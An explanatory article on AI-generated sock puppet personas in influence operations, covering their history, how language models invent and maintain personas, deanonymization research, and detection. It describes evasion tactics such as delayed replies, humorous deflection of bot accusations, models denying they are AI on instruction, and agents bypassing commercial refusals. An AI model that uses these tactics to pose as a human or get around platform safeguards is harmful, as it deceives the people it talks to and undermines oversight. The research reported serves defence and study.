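# AI-generated sock puppet personas: how they are made, how they gain an audience and how they are detected

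## What a sock puppet persona is

A sock puppet is an online account that someone operates under a false identity to deceive others about who is speaking. The persona is the invented person the account presents, with a name, a face, a biography, views, habits and a history of posts that makes the rest believable. Lone users have run sock puppets to win arguments or praise their own work, and governments, political consultants and fraudsters have run them in bulk. Until recently, a human had to invent each persona and write everything in its name. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language, can now do much of that work. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, identified generative AI in every covert influence network described in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), though some networks used it only for profile photos.

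Most of the sock puppets that researchers study belong to influence operations. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, define these as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". The message can be true or false, and the operator can be anyone, at home or abroad. An operation may try to change people's minds, stir up those who already agree, or just distract people from an awkward story by filling their feeds with other material. Outside politics, scammers use the same kind of account to find victims, and some sales firms have used it to find customers.

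### False identity and automation

Automation and deception are different things, but people tend to confuse them by calling any suspicious account a bot. A social bot is a social media account whose actions are chosen wholly or partly by software. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older bots, which followed fixed scripts and rules, with newer ones that use a language model to write something suited to the conversation. It also describes social bots in general as programs that mimic human interaction, which adds to the confusion by making pretence part of the definition. An account that posts earthquake readings every ten minutes is automated but doesn't pretend to be anything else, whereas an office worker who spends the day posing online as a retired miner deceives readers with every post without using any automation.

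So whether the identity is false and whether software is at the controls are separate questions, and every combination of answers exists:

| | A human chooses the actions | Software chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Open identity | A voter who posts under their own name | A labelled account that posts earthquake readings |
| False identity | An office worker who poses as a retired miner | An AI system that poses as a local voter |

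A detector that looks only for signs of automation would flag the earthquake account but not the office worker. Operators have long exploited this weakness. Goldstein and colleagues point out that click farms, which hire people to click on content by hand, can avoid bot detection because their workers behave in some ways like genuine users.

The degree of human control also varies. An employee might approve each post a model drafts, or leave the software alone for weeks. Human control is weakest with an agent, a language model that can use tools such as a web browser to carry out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent can open an account, fill in the profile and reply to strangers without anyone approving each step. If it runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run, the model's developer cannot see what the operator is doing or cut the operator off.

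### Hard cases

The definition of a sock puppet has two parts, a false identity and an intent to deceive people about who is speaking, and both need some testing.

A pseudonym alone does not make an account a sock puppet. If a civil servant blogs as "Nightjar", readers can see that the real name is missing and can discount what they read accordingly. If Nightjar claims to be a nurse in Lagos, readers have a false reason to trust the account. Operators seek this kind of trust. In 2026, Meta removed an Iranian network whose accounts posed as researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates to audiences in Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries. The civil servant would also be sock puppeting if they opened a second pseudonymous account to agree with the first.

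A labelled bot is not a sock puppet either, provided that readers see the label. If the label is only on the bot's profile page and nobody sees it in the comment threads where the bot argues, the operator is at the very least relying on readers to mistake the bot for a person.

A politician's account is not a sock puppet if staff or a language model write its posts, because the politician has put a name to them and has to answer for them. Readers want to know who that person is when they ask who is speaking. The same staff would be running sock puppets if they posed as ordinary constituents who admire the politician. Something close to this happened in Brazil, where Facebook in 2020 suspended fake personas linked to lawmakers, President Jair Bolsonaro and two of his sons. Goldstein and colleagues cite the case as a domestic influence operation.

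Synthetic influencers who never claim to be human are harder to classify. They fall outside the definition if the operator says plainly that they are synthetic, but probably not if the operator keeps quiet and benefits from the misunderstanding. A company can post generated pictures of a young woman, with captions about travel and breakfast, without ever saying that she exists. This involves no outright lie, but an ordinary profile already implies a real person, which is why hardly any sock puppet says "I am a human being". For example, one Instagram biography that Meta published introduced "Ani", aged 25, of Berlin and Yerevan, who offered honest opinions about Armenia. Her age and two home cities were enough to suggest a person, but Ani was probably AI-generated and belonged to a network that Meta traced to ANO Dialog, an organisation with links to the Russian state.

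Under this definition, a real person who takes money to post a script is not a sock puppet, which some will find too lenient. The name and face are genuine, and readers can hold that person to what they post, but the sponsor is hidden. This is a deception, and perhaps a serious one, but it is closer to an undisclosed advertisement than to an invented speaker. Platforms have had trouble with the similar case of organised supporters. In 2020 Twitter and Facebook took down accounts tied to Turning Point Action, an affiliate of a conservative American youth organisation, after The Washington Post reported that their posts were part of a coordinated effort, according to the Social Science Research Council's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* includes the researcher Shannon McGregor's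 reply that campaigns routinely enlist supporters for coordinated posting.

Finally, a company may say that its fake accounts are defensive research. The Israeli firm IntelEye said this of roughly 1,000 AI-run accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). If true, that explanation affects how much blame the company deserves, but the accounts were still sock puppets, because a test of this kind works only if strangers believe the accounts are people.

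### Why Meta's definition turns on behaviour

The most widely used official term in this area is Meta's "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Nathaniel Gleicher, then head of cybersecurity policy at Facebook, introduced it in 2018 as a loose description of pages or people that work together to mislead others. *Towards a New Typology for ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour’* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a talk in which the researcher Richard Rogers argued that the company later narrowed the term. Under Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, it applies where "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped that condition, so an operation with purely commercial aims can presumably qualify. The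 company also replaced the phrase "inauthentic accounts" with "false identities", so the test now applies to the person an account presents rather than to the account itself.

Whether an account counts as a sock puppet does not depend on what it posts. This principle goes back at least to Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), in which the company said that it acts on the behaviour it sees, regardless of who is behind it or what they say.

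Meta has a good reason not to rely on content to identify these campaigns, because content does not distinguish deceptive operators from ordinary users. Operators reuse real posts to build an audience, and real people unwittingly pass on memes that operators made, as Facebook explained in a report that Columbia Journalism Review quotes. In one campaign that Meta took down in 2026, Russian operators promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president. A rule against false content would not have applied to those articles, and a rule against the articles themselves would have applied to every reader who shared them in good faith. Meta's policy is no doubt also convenient for a company with users of every political party, and it can look like a way to avoid judging propaganda.

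The behavioural test also has weaknesses. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek objected in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020) that "coordination and authenticity are not binary states but matters of degree". She argued that deciding where to draw the line involves value judgements, and that all sorts of actors will exploit the ambiguity. Facebook conceded part of this a few months later, when Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, began to publish cases that fell short of the full definition and acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct. The objection seems strongest against the word "coordinated", since a fan club and a troll farm both coordinate. It has less force against false identity, because whether the nurse in Lagos exists is a question of fact, even if an investigator cannot always answer it.

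### Sock puppets before language models

The best-known older operation was run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed people to pose as Americans online. The wider Russian effort to interfere in the 2016 presidential election took hundreds of people, according to *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The agency's staff pretended to be Black Americans and conservative activists, and sent direct messages to members of the communities they were imitating. In 2016 they organised both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. The work took skill, and writing in a foreign language left traces. Goldstein and colleagues list a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, and a backtick where an American would type an apostrophe.

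The United States military was also interested in sock puppets. In March 2011 The Guardian revealed, in a story reprinted by Common Dreams (2011), that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had awarded a $2.76 million contract for an "online persona management service" to Ntrepid, a newly formed company in Los Angeles. Boing Boing's *US military launches Operation Sock Puppet* (2011) noted that each service member was to control up to ten personas. Up to 50 controllers were to work at once, for a maximum of 500 personas. Each persona needed a convincing background, history and supporting details, according to the contract terms that Privacy SOS reproduced. Central Command disputed The Guardian's account of the programme. It said that it would not address audiences in English and was not targeting Facebook or Twitter, but declined to say whether the system was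 in operation. In April 2011 the activist Aaron Swartz filed a records request (*Persona Management Software*) asking the Air Force for the winning proposal and any documents on the tool's use. The contract is good evidence of what a military buyer wanted, but not of how anyone used the software. It also indicates that, even with software to help, the buyer expected one person to manage no more than ten personas.

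Around 2019, operators also began using AI-generated profile photos. They usually made them with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one generates images and the other tries to distinguish them from real photographs, until the generated images look real. Before that, operators often stole photos, and a suspicious reader could find the owner with an image search. This doesn't work for a generated face because it has no owner. Meta calls synthetic profile photos the earliest and most common use of AI in influence operations. People still had to write the personas' posts at that time.

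### What researchers expected

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, raised the question of whether the writing would also be automated. Ben Buchanan and colleagues at CSET tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. It excelled, with little human help, at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. It did well at writing a story from a headline and reasonably well at rewriting news articles from a new point of view, although that test was small. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. For messages that targeted particular groups or tried to change people's views, the researchers paired the model with human operators, who selected or edited the output.

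The researchers concluded that GPT-3 would help human operators produce passable or good messages at a much greater scale, but would not replace all of them. "No currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA," they wrote of the Internet Research Agency, in a line quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). They were describing the systems of 2021, and they called their results a low-end estimate. Their practical advice has held up better. Because the model's prose was so hard to distinguish from human prose, they recommended targeting the fake accounts that spread it rather than trying to work out who or what had written it.

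Goldstein and colleagues made broader predictions two years later, after a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. They expected cheaper text to draw in more propagandists and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. They also expected operators to write more convincingly for cultures they did not know. Investigators often find linked accounts by looking for identical pasted text, and the group thought this clue would disappear because a model can word the same point differently every time. They expected new tactics too, including social media personas that hold personal conversations with their targets. They called all this speculative but cited small demonstrations. In one, a Harvard medical student submitted comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme that GPT-2, a still weaker model, had written in the voice of ordinary citizens, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by real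 people.

### The costs that a model lowers

A language model makes it easier to invent people, write as them, and keep them consistent. An operator still has to obtain accounts and attract readers.

Inventing the persona is the simplest of these. Someone once had to think up a plausible job, home town and set of grievances for each one. A model can produce a hundred such biographies in the time a person needs for one, and Goldstein and colleagues gave this lower "overhead in persona creation" as one reason to expect more operators.

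Writing was the larger expense because each persona needed new posts and replies, in the right language and idiom, for as long as it stayed active. The Internet Research Agency paid staff to write them. A language model can generate them using computing time instead, and it is less likely to make the small mistakes that used to reveal the staff as foreign.

Consistency gets less attention than either, but the difficulty of maintaining it may have limited the older operations most. A persona who has two children in March cannot have none in June, and a worker with ten personas has ten such histories to keep straight. A model can read a persona's biography and earlier posts before writing each new post. AI can now keep a persona's pictures consistent too. ANO Dialog's operators made videos whose subjects matched the personas' generated profile photos. Meta judged that this degree of persona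 management would once have taken significant manual effort. Another Russian network gave its invented people matching photos and videos, along with AI-generated supporting material such as biographies and research articles, and Meta calls the result a "full-stack synthetic persona".

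## Personas built from real people's data

Operators have good reasons to take material from real people, even though a model can invent a biography. They can copy a photo or a name. They can have a model infer a stranger's age, home or job from old posts, then use the results to choose a target or add details to a persona. They can draw traits from surveys or web text so that a large batch of personas resembles a population. They can also have a model imitate the way nurses or retired miners talk, without using any one person's data.

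### Copied photos and names

Copying is the oldest of these methods, and operators still use it even though image generators are available. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that Meta attributed to Inter-Services Public Relations, the Pakistani military's media wing. Its fake accounts posed as citizens, journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province where separatists have long fought the central government. The operators stole pictures of people in regional dress and paired them with Balochi names. They praised Balochi culture, posted pictures of Balochi flags, and used these apparently proud locals to promote the central government. About 64,000 accounts followed the network's Pages.

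The same operators generated photorealistic "journalists" for video interviews, so they could presumably have generated the profile photos too. Meta doesn't say why they stole real ones instead. One possible reason is that a generator might get the clothes or background slightly wrong in ways that local people would notice.

The Iranian network that posed as nurses and women's rights advocates in Africa also used pictures of local people, overlaid with activist symbols. Meta concluded that the pictures helped the accounts gain credibility and hide their Iranian origin. The operators posted in local activists' Facebook groups, where a believable local face probably mattered more than in a busy comment thread.

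Names can be more useful than faces, because a real name may come with a reputation. In another case from Meta, a Russian network promoted opinion articles to audiences in sub-Saharan Africa. The articles appeared on legitimate news sites, some under invented names and others under the names of real people who had not written them. Readers may find nothing about an invented analyst, but if they look up a real one, they find a career and have no obvious reason to suspect the byline.

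### Inferring traits from posts

People reveal a lot about themselves without meaning to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, a city known for this manoeuvre.

The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles, with comments from 2012 to early 2016, and had nine models guess up to eight attributes of each author. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its top three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and worst on income (62.5%). The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took about a 240th of the time. The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names, dates and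 other identifying words, and GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, since the users never confirmed anything themselves. The researchers read the profiles, wrote down the traits they could infer, and kept only the labels they were quite certain of. They had also picked forums where people were likely to disclose personal details, so GPT-4's accuracy for a random Reddit user would probably have been lower.

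In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 people rated a model's inferences about them from 0 to 5. Only 13 of the 252 ratings were below 4, and two participants gave 11 of those. Self-ratings are better evidence than a stranger's labels, but the sample is tiny and people may give high ratings to any description that sounds roughly like them. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even simple classifiers could detect age and gender from Reddit comments, while personality was harder to detect and depended more on context. An operator who models a persona on someone's posts can therefore expect to get that person's age and gender right more often than their personality.

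The inferences may also rest on only a few posts. *GraphProfiler* (2026) introduced a profiler that cites the posts behind each guess. It scored 86.7% on a benchmark of synthetic profiles and 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments. These figures are close to GPT-4's in 2023, but the tests differ too much to show whether models have improved. When the researchers deleted the cited posts, the profiler did much worse than when they deleted the same number at random. Deleting a few posts may therefore remove much of what an old account reveals about its owner.

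Operators can use inferences about people to decide whom to approach and which persona to use. According to Meta, the Balochistan network used AI tools to identify potential targets. In a covert persuasion experiment, University of Zurich researchers had a model infer Reddit users' traits to tailor replies to them.

### Linking an account to a named person

Age, job and home town together can be enough to identify someone. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) used LinkedIn's search filters to narrow down who ten Reddit users might be, choosing the users whose inferred traits seemed most identifying. More recent agents do the whole search themselves.

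Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the agent the summary and a search tool. It named 226 of the users correctly (67%), got 25 wrong and made no identification for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers could check the answers only because these users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, which means they were not trying to hide their identities. The researchers accept that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

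In another experiment, they split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets, as if each user had two accounts, and had models match the sets using only the film opinions. When they required 99% of the claimed matches to be correct, the method found only 2.8% of users. When they required 90%, it found 3.1% of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. So pseudonymity still offers some protection to people who say little, but much less to those who have posted for years.

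Location data can serve the same purpose. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) describes agents that started from records of people's movements and identified 72% of the people who could be singled out from those records. On average, an attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24.

Impersonators are more likely to start with a name and then look for details of that person's life. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent to do this and tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Given only a name and an affiliation, the version that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found an average of 96 facts per person, of which 93% were accurate. Human experts found 15, all accurate, in slightly less time. The agent's success rate at finding genuine photos of the right person was 83%, compared with 40% for the experts. The researchers put the cost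 at under $3 a person. They chose academics as a worst case because they leave long public records, so the agent would presumably find less about a plumber, for example.

Safeguards in commercial models offer limited protection. Google's deep research product refused every request in this study, but the same underlying model refused only 3% when it ran inside the researchers' agent. Some models also identify people without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 4.5 linked data to identities at rates of 70% to 80% during routine analysis, compared with 0% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

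*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) comes closest to showing what a persona based on a real person would look like. Wen and Li gathered public facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. For each person, a small, cheap model wrote an interview about using AI at work, in that person's voice but without their name. Thirty readers judged a mixture of these and real interviews. They took the synthetic interviews for real 105 times out of 150 and the real ones 103 times out of 150, which suggests they could not tell the two apart.

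The interviews could also be traced to the people who gave them. The best agents correctly named the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews, and two of the five best setups used open-weight models. Masking the remaining names of people, places and organisations gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that at least one agent had already solved, at least one agent still identified the person 85.3% of the time. The interviewees had a public presence, so the results may not hold for the general population, but they suggest that changing the name in a real person's life story does little to hide who that person is.

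### Drawing traits from a population

An operator who needs one persona can invent a biography or borrow a real person's. Making a thousand that pass for a cross-section of voters is harder, because a model given the same request repeatedly tends to produce similar characters. Researchers with legitimate aims have had the same problem.

Ge, Chan and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent created Persona Hub, a collection of a billion short descriptions of people, to make training data more varied (*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, 2024). A model will write different maths problems for a nurse and a lorry driver, for example. To build the collection, they gave a model large amounts of web text and had it describe the kind of person who might write, read or like each piece. From an article on vaccine schedules, it might describe a children's nurse. The model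 then added people connected to those it had already described, such as the nurse's patients, and software removed near-duplicates. Web text over-represents people who write online or whom others write about, so a random sample from Persona Hub would not resemble an electorate.

Surveys give the right proportions for each trait, but drawing the traits separately can produce unrealistic combinations. Suppose that 10% of a population is retired and 5% is under 25. If software draws work status and age independently, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the personas, or about five in 1,000, will be retired people under 25, when the true number is close to zero. Checking one trait at a time would miss the mistake, because the 1,000 personas would still include about 100 retired people and 50 people under 25. Similarly, if 15% of the population is over 65, only about 15 of the 100 retired personas will be that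 old, when most of them should be.

The solution is to draw the traits jointly. Software can pick the work status first and then pick an age from the ages of people with that status, using the rule

P(retired and under 25) = P(retired) × P(under 25, given retired).

Another method is to copy one survey respondent's answers as a set, since any combination of answers from a real person is possible. Clashes between traits become more likely as personas become more detailed. If each persona has ten pairs of traits, and each pair independently has a 0.5% chance of clashing, about 5% of personas will contain a clash. Copying all of a respondent's answers avoids this, but the persona then describes a real person.

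Park, Zou and colleagues went further in this direction, with consent, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the agents' answers matched those of the people they were based on about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the paper's headline result of 85%. Agents given only demographic details scored 71% on this measure.

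The team built these agents so that social scientists could test questions and policies on a simulated public. For deception, the gap between 85% and 71% matters most, because it shows how much a list of age, sex, race and politics leaves out about a person. An operator doesn't have two-hour interviews with strangers, but a decade of someone's posts might partly substitute for one.

### Imitating a group

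Models given only a group label tend to produce caricatures. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people of various races and genders, and compared the results with human-written descriptions for the same prompts. The models' descriptions contained more racial stereotypes. Many seemed positive, such as the "strong" and "resilient" Black woman, which may be why filters for offensive language did not remove them.

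Model-made populations are also too uniform. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT answer political questions in the role of each of a series of real survey respondents. The averages were close to those of the real survey, but the answers varied less than people's do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 human participants in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Models asked to speak as a member of a group often gave answers closer to what outsiders imagine the group would say than to what its members said.

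All three studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. The interviews that fooled Wen and Li's readers came from a newer model, which was also given a real person's details. Park and colleagues found that agents based on interviews were less biased across racial and ideological groups than agents given only demographic labels. Detail about individuals probably reduces caricature, which gives operators another motive to take real people's data.

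A stereotyped persona may still be good enough for operations that only need to convince outsiders. Members of the group might find it false, but outsiders who share the stereotype might find it especially convincing. The Balochistan network had a harder task because its targets were in Pakistan, and some of them presumably knew what Balochi activists sound like.

### Making the parts agree

A persona is more persuasive when its face, voice, job and publications support one another. The basic method is to choose a description and a reference picture and generate everything else from them. Image and video tools can start from an existing picture, so the same invented woman can appear at a desk, on a beach and in a talking video. The description supplies her biography and the subjects she posts about.

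In an Iranian network that Meta caught early, a small group of elaborate personas produced original posts. They included an American political scientist with a doctorate and an Albanian satirical cartoonist. Each had a backstory, a job and several AI-generated pictures, and one appeared on both Instagram and Threads with different photos of the same nonexistent person. The operators put much less effort into the accounts that only liked and shared these posts.

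The Russian network that Meta described with the phrase "full-stack synthetic persona" also invented an employer for its personas, the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank based in Israel. The institute's Instagram presence featured fictitious analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees, who spoke to the camera in videos. It published a "Burke Sovereignty Index", which purported to measure how independent each country really was and supported the argument that Western institutions were eroding sovereignty. Meta also found that the operators had posted fabricated papers under fictitious authors' names on real academic hosting sites. Anyone checking a persona's credentials would therefore find both the institute and its apparent research.

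Much of that research belonged to other people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that, of 36 reviewed articles that the institute's website linked to its experts, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also used the photo of an Australian professor of food chemistry, presented the professor as a migration specialist and credited them with a paper on migration policy. One of the paper's real authors had a similar name, so this may have been a mix-up.

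Meta lists research articles among the AI-generated material that such personas used, whereas OpenAI says that its models did not write the website's articles and that the operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts and comments. Both accounts can be right, since operators can use several companies' tools and neither company sees all their activity. The institute combined generated faces, stolen scholarship and probably machine-translated text. One article, for example, called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

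Mistakes like these limit what consistency can achieve. More supporting material helps a persona pass a quick check, but it also gives a patient investigator more to test. The network also attracted few followers on Meta's platforms, with only about 200 accounts following its Pages and a similar number following its Instagram accounts.

### How well synthetic faces pass

Researchers have tested the face more directly than any other part of a persona. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid showed 315 people a mixture of real portraits and faces made by a generative adversarial network. The participants classified 48.2% of them correctly, slightly below chance. A second group, which received some training and feedback after each answer, reached only 59%. A third group rated the faces for trustworthiness on a seven-point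 scale, without being asked which were fake. They gave the synthetic faces an average of 4.82 and the real ones 4.48, a small difference that favours the persona's operator.

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) found a stronger effect for White faces. The participants, all White, judged 66% of the synthetic faces to be human but only 51% of the real ones. Those who made the most mistakes tended to be the most confident. The effect did not extend to faces of other races, perhaps because the generator was trained mainly on pictures of White people. If so, operators who posed as Africans or Balochis in those years had a practical reason to steal photos rather than generate them.

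These experiments tested single, cropped portraits from a type of generator that newer systems have overtaken. Software and trained examiners can find clues that casual viewers miss. On the other hand, participants knew that some of the faces were fake and were looking for them. Someone scrolling through comments sees only a thumbnail-sized face and has no particular reason to suspect it is fake.

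### Harm to the people behind the data

When a sock puppet uses a real person's photo, that person appears to hold views they may detest. In Balochistan, appearing to support the central government could bring suspicion or worse from neighbours, although Meta did not report any such incident. The food chemist faces a milder problem, since colleagues may see her picture beside another scholar's work on a Russian front's website. The scholars whose articles the institute copied lost credit for them, and their work made a campaign they had not joined look more respectable. Most people whose pictures are copied will never find out, because nobody notifies them.

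Inference can harm people even if no persona ever uses their name or face. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people and found that they considered it more invasive to combine scattered facts into a profile than to look up any one of them. They disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invaded privacy at all. These views can be compatible, since someone may accept that a university newsletter names prizewinners but object when software combines that with their holiday photos and their complaints about a landlord. Deleting the original posts may come too late, because the researchers found cases in which AI search tools still displayed profiles afterwards.

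Mistaken identifications can harm people who had no connection with the original posts. Wen and Li looked at cases in which the right name appeared in an agent's search results but the agent chose a different answer. In 81.6% of these cases, it named a specific, innocent person. An operator who relied on that answer would base a persona or harassment campaign on the wrong person.

Using a generated face avoids stealing a real person's photo, but the persona can still harm the group it imitates. When readers learn that a foreign or military press office invented some of the Balochi activists or Nigerian nurses they see online, they have reason to doubt the real ones, who then have to prove that they exist before people will listen to them.

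## How a persona converses and passes for a person

Once an operator has invented a persona's biography, the account has to stay in character every time it replies to someone. Software can do this by repeating a cycle in which it reads a post, looks up what it has stored about the persona, decides whether to respond, writes any reply in the persona's voice, and records what happened.

### The conversation cycle

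The record is necessary because a language model does not retain earlier conversations by itself. It works only from the text it receives with each request, so the operator's software has to include the relevant facts about the persona every time.

Suppose an account poses as a retired miner, and a woman in a local Facebook group complains that the council is cutting a bus route. The software gives the model her post and the miner's record. The record includes his dislike of the council and a conversation last month in which he told her that his wife was in hospital. The model chooses to comment, and writes that he takes that bus to visit his wife. The software then adds this detail to the record. Otherwise, he might say next week that he drives to the hospital.

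For a persona, deciding whether to act matters as much as deciding what to write. People scroll past most of what they see, so an account that answered every post on its client's favourite subject would soon look odd. A persona also needs other things to talk about. In a 2026 case, OpenAI found that an operation had stressed "real, trustworthy and daily life personas" in its own report on its Facebook work, with lifestyle and professional posts alongside the commentary.

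### An influence service that ran on Claude

The most detailed public example of this cycle is a commercial influence service that used Anthropic's Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook and gave each a persona with distinct political views. Its clients appeared to be from several countries.

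The Hacker News (2025), which quotes Anthropic's longer report on the case, mentions at least four campaigns. Some messages praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others discussed energy security for European audiences or cultural identity for Iranian ones, and some supported Albanian and Kenyan political figures. Anthropic considered the messages consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but had not confirmed a link to any state.

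The operator kept a record of each persona's attributes, its past engagement with other accounts and the themes it was promoting. The records were in JSON, a format that labels each piece of information so that software can find or change it separately. This let the operator keep a persona consistent across platforms and update many accounts at once.

When a persona came across someone's post, Claude chose whether to like it, share it, comment on it or ignore it, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. It also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting pictures. Operators had already used models to write posts, but Anthropic considered it new for a model to choose a persona's actions.

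The operator also instructed the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm if anyone called them bots. This may work better than a denial, because a joke contains no claim that anyone can check, and plenty of real people would respond to the accusation the same way.

None of the content went viral, but the operator wanted long-term engagement rather than sudden popularity. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. A persona can engage with a stranger by liking a single post, so that number doesn't show how many people replied, let alone how many believed they were talking to a person.

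### What breaks the illusion

Long conversations cause trouble because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues faced this problem when they built an AI agent that posed as a new friend on WhatsApp for a week. Their study, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), examined how language models might automate romance scams. The agent worked from its most recent messages and summaries of earlier days. Any summary leaves things out, so a system like this might keep the fact that someone has a brother but lose the fact that he is ill. Perfect recall is also suspicious, and the researchers noted that a believable persona needs some lapses. These have to be lapses a person would plausibly make, since people forget what a friend told them last Tuesday but not how many children they have.

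A persona's opinions can also change through persona drift, in which a model's replies gradually move away from the character it is supposed to play. One likely cause is that models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tested ordinary chatbots rather than sock puppets, and found that their stated opinions moved towards those of their human partners by more than the partners noticed. A persona created to defend a policy might therefore end up conceding the argument. The other person may just think they have been persuasive, but someone who compares the account's conversations could find that it has taken inconsistent positions. Sending the persona's record with every request may limit drift, but the study did not test that.

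Readers can notice some signs of machine-written text, such as its tone, without any tools, while statistical detectors look for subtler patterns. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants complained that AI-generated Reddit discussions were too polite and formal, with none of the usual slang or swearing. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) measured similar differences in live group chats. People wrote an average of 5.3 words per message, while the bots wrote more than three times as many. The bots also sent about 3.5 times as many messages and made about half as many spelling mistakes.

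Commercial models decline some requests, and a careless system may post the refusal as the persona's own comment, revealing that the account is automated. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) mentions a network of social bots that investigators identified only because it had accidentally posted such self-revealing messages. Investigators are bound to know more about careless networks than careful ones, so these examples are weak evidence of how common the mistake is.

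Refusals may also become rarer because operators can retrain small open-weight models, as *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) points out. Even the commercial models in Gressel and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, would deny being an AI after a single instruction to do so.

Timing can also reveal that an account is automated. Software can answer within a second at any hour, and a model does not track how much time has passed since the last message, so it may continue yesterday's conversation as if there had been no break. The WhatsApp agent therefore waited before replying and went offline overnight. Some participants still had doubts at times, usually because the agent seemed to know about everything.

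### Judges who know a bot may be present

Most experiments on whether people notice that they are talking to a machine are versions of a test the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then tries to tell which is which. The judges know that one of the two is a machine, so they are most like a moderator, or a reader who already suspects an account.

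Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a modern version of the Turing test at the University of California San Diego. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a model at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked which one was human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of games when it had instructions to play a particular kind of person. Without those instructions, judges picked it in 36%. Judges picked Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56% of games with the instructions and 38% without them.

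The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes it as the first empirical evidence that a modern system can pass a standard Turing test. Jones told UC San Diego that, with the right prompts, models can show the same tone, directness, humour and fallibility as people. A general-purpose chatbot with no character to play is fairly easy to spot, but a sock puppet's operator has already given the model a character, so the study's higher scores are more relevant to sock puppets than its lower ones.

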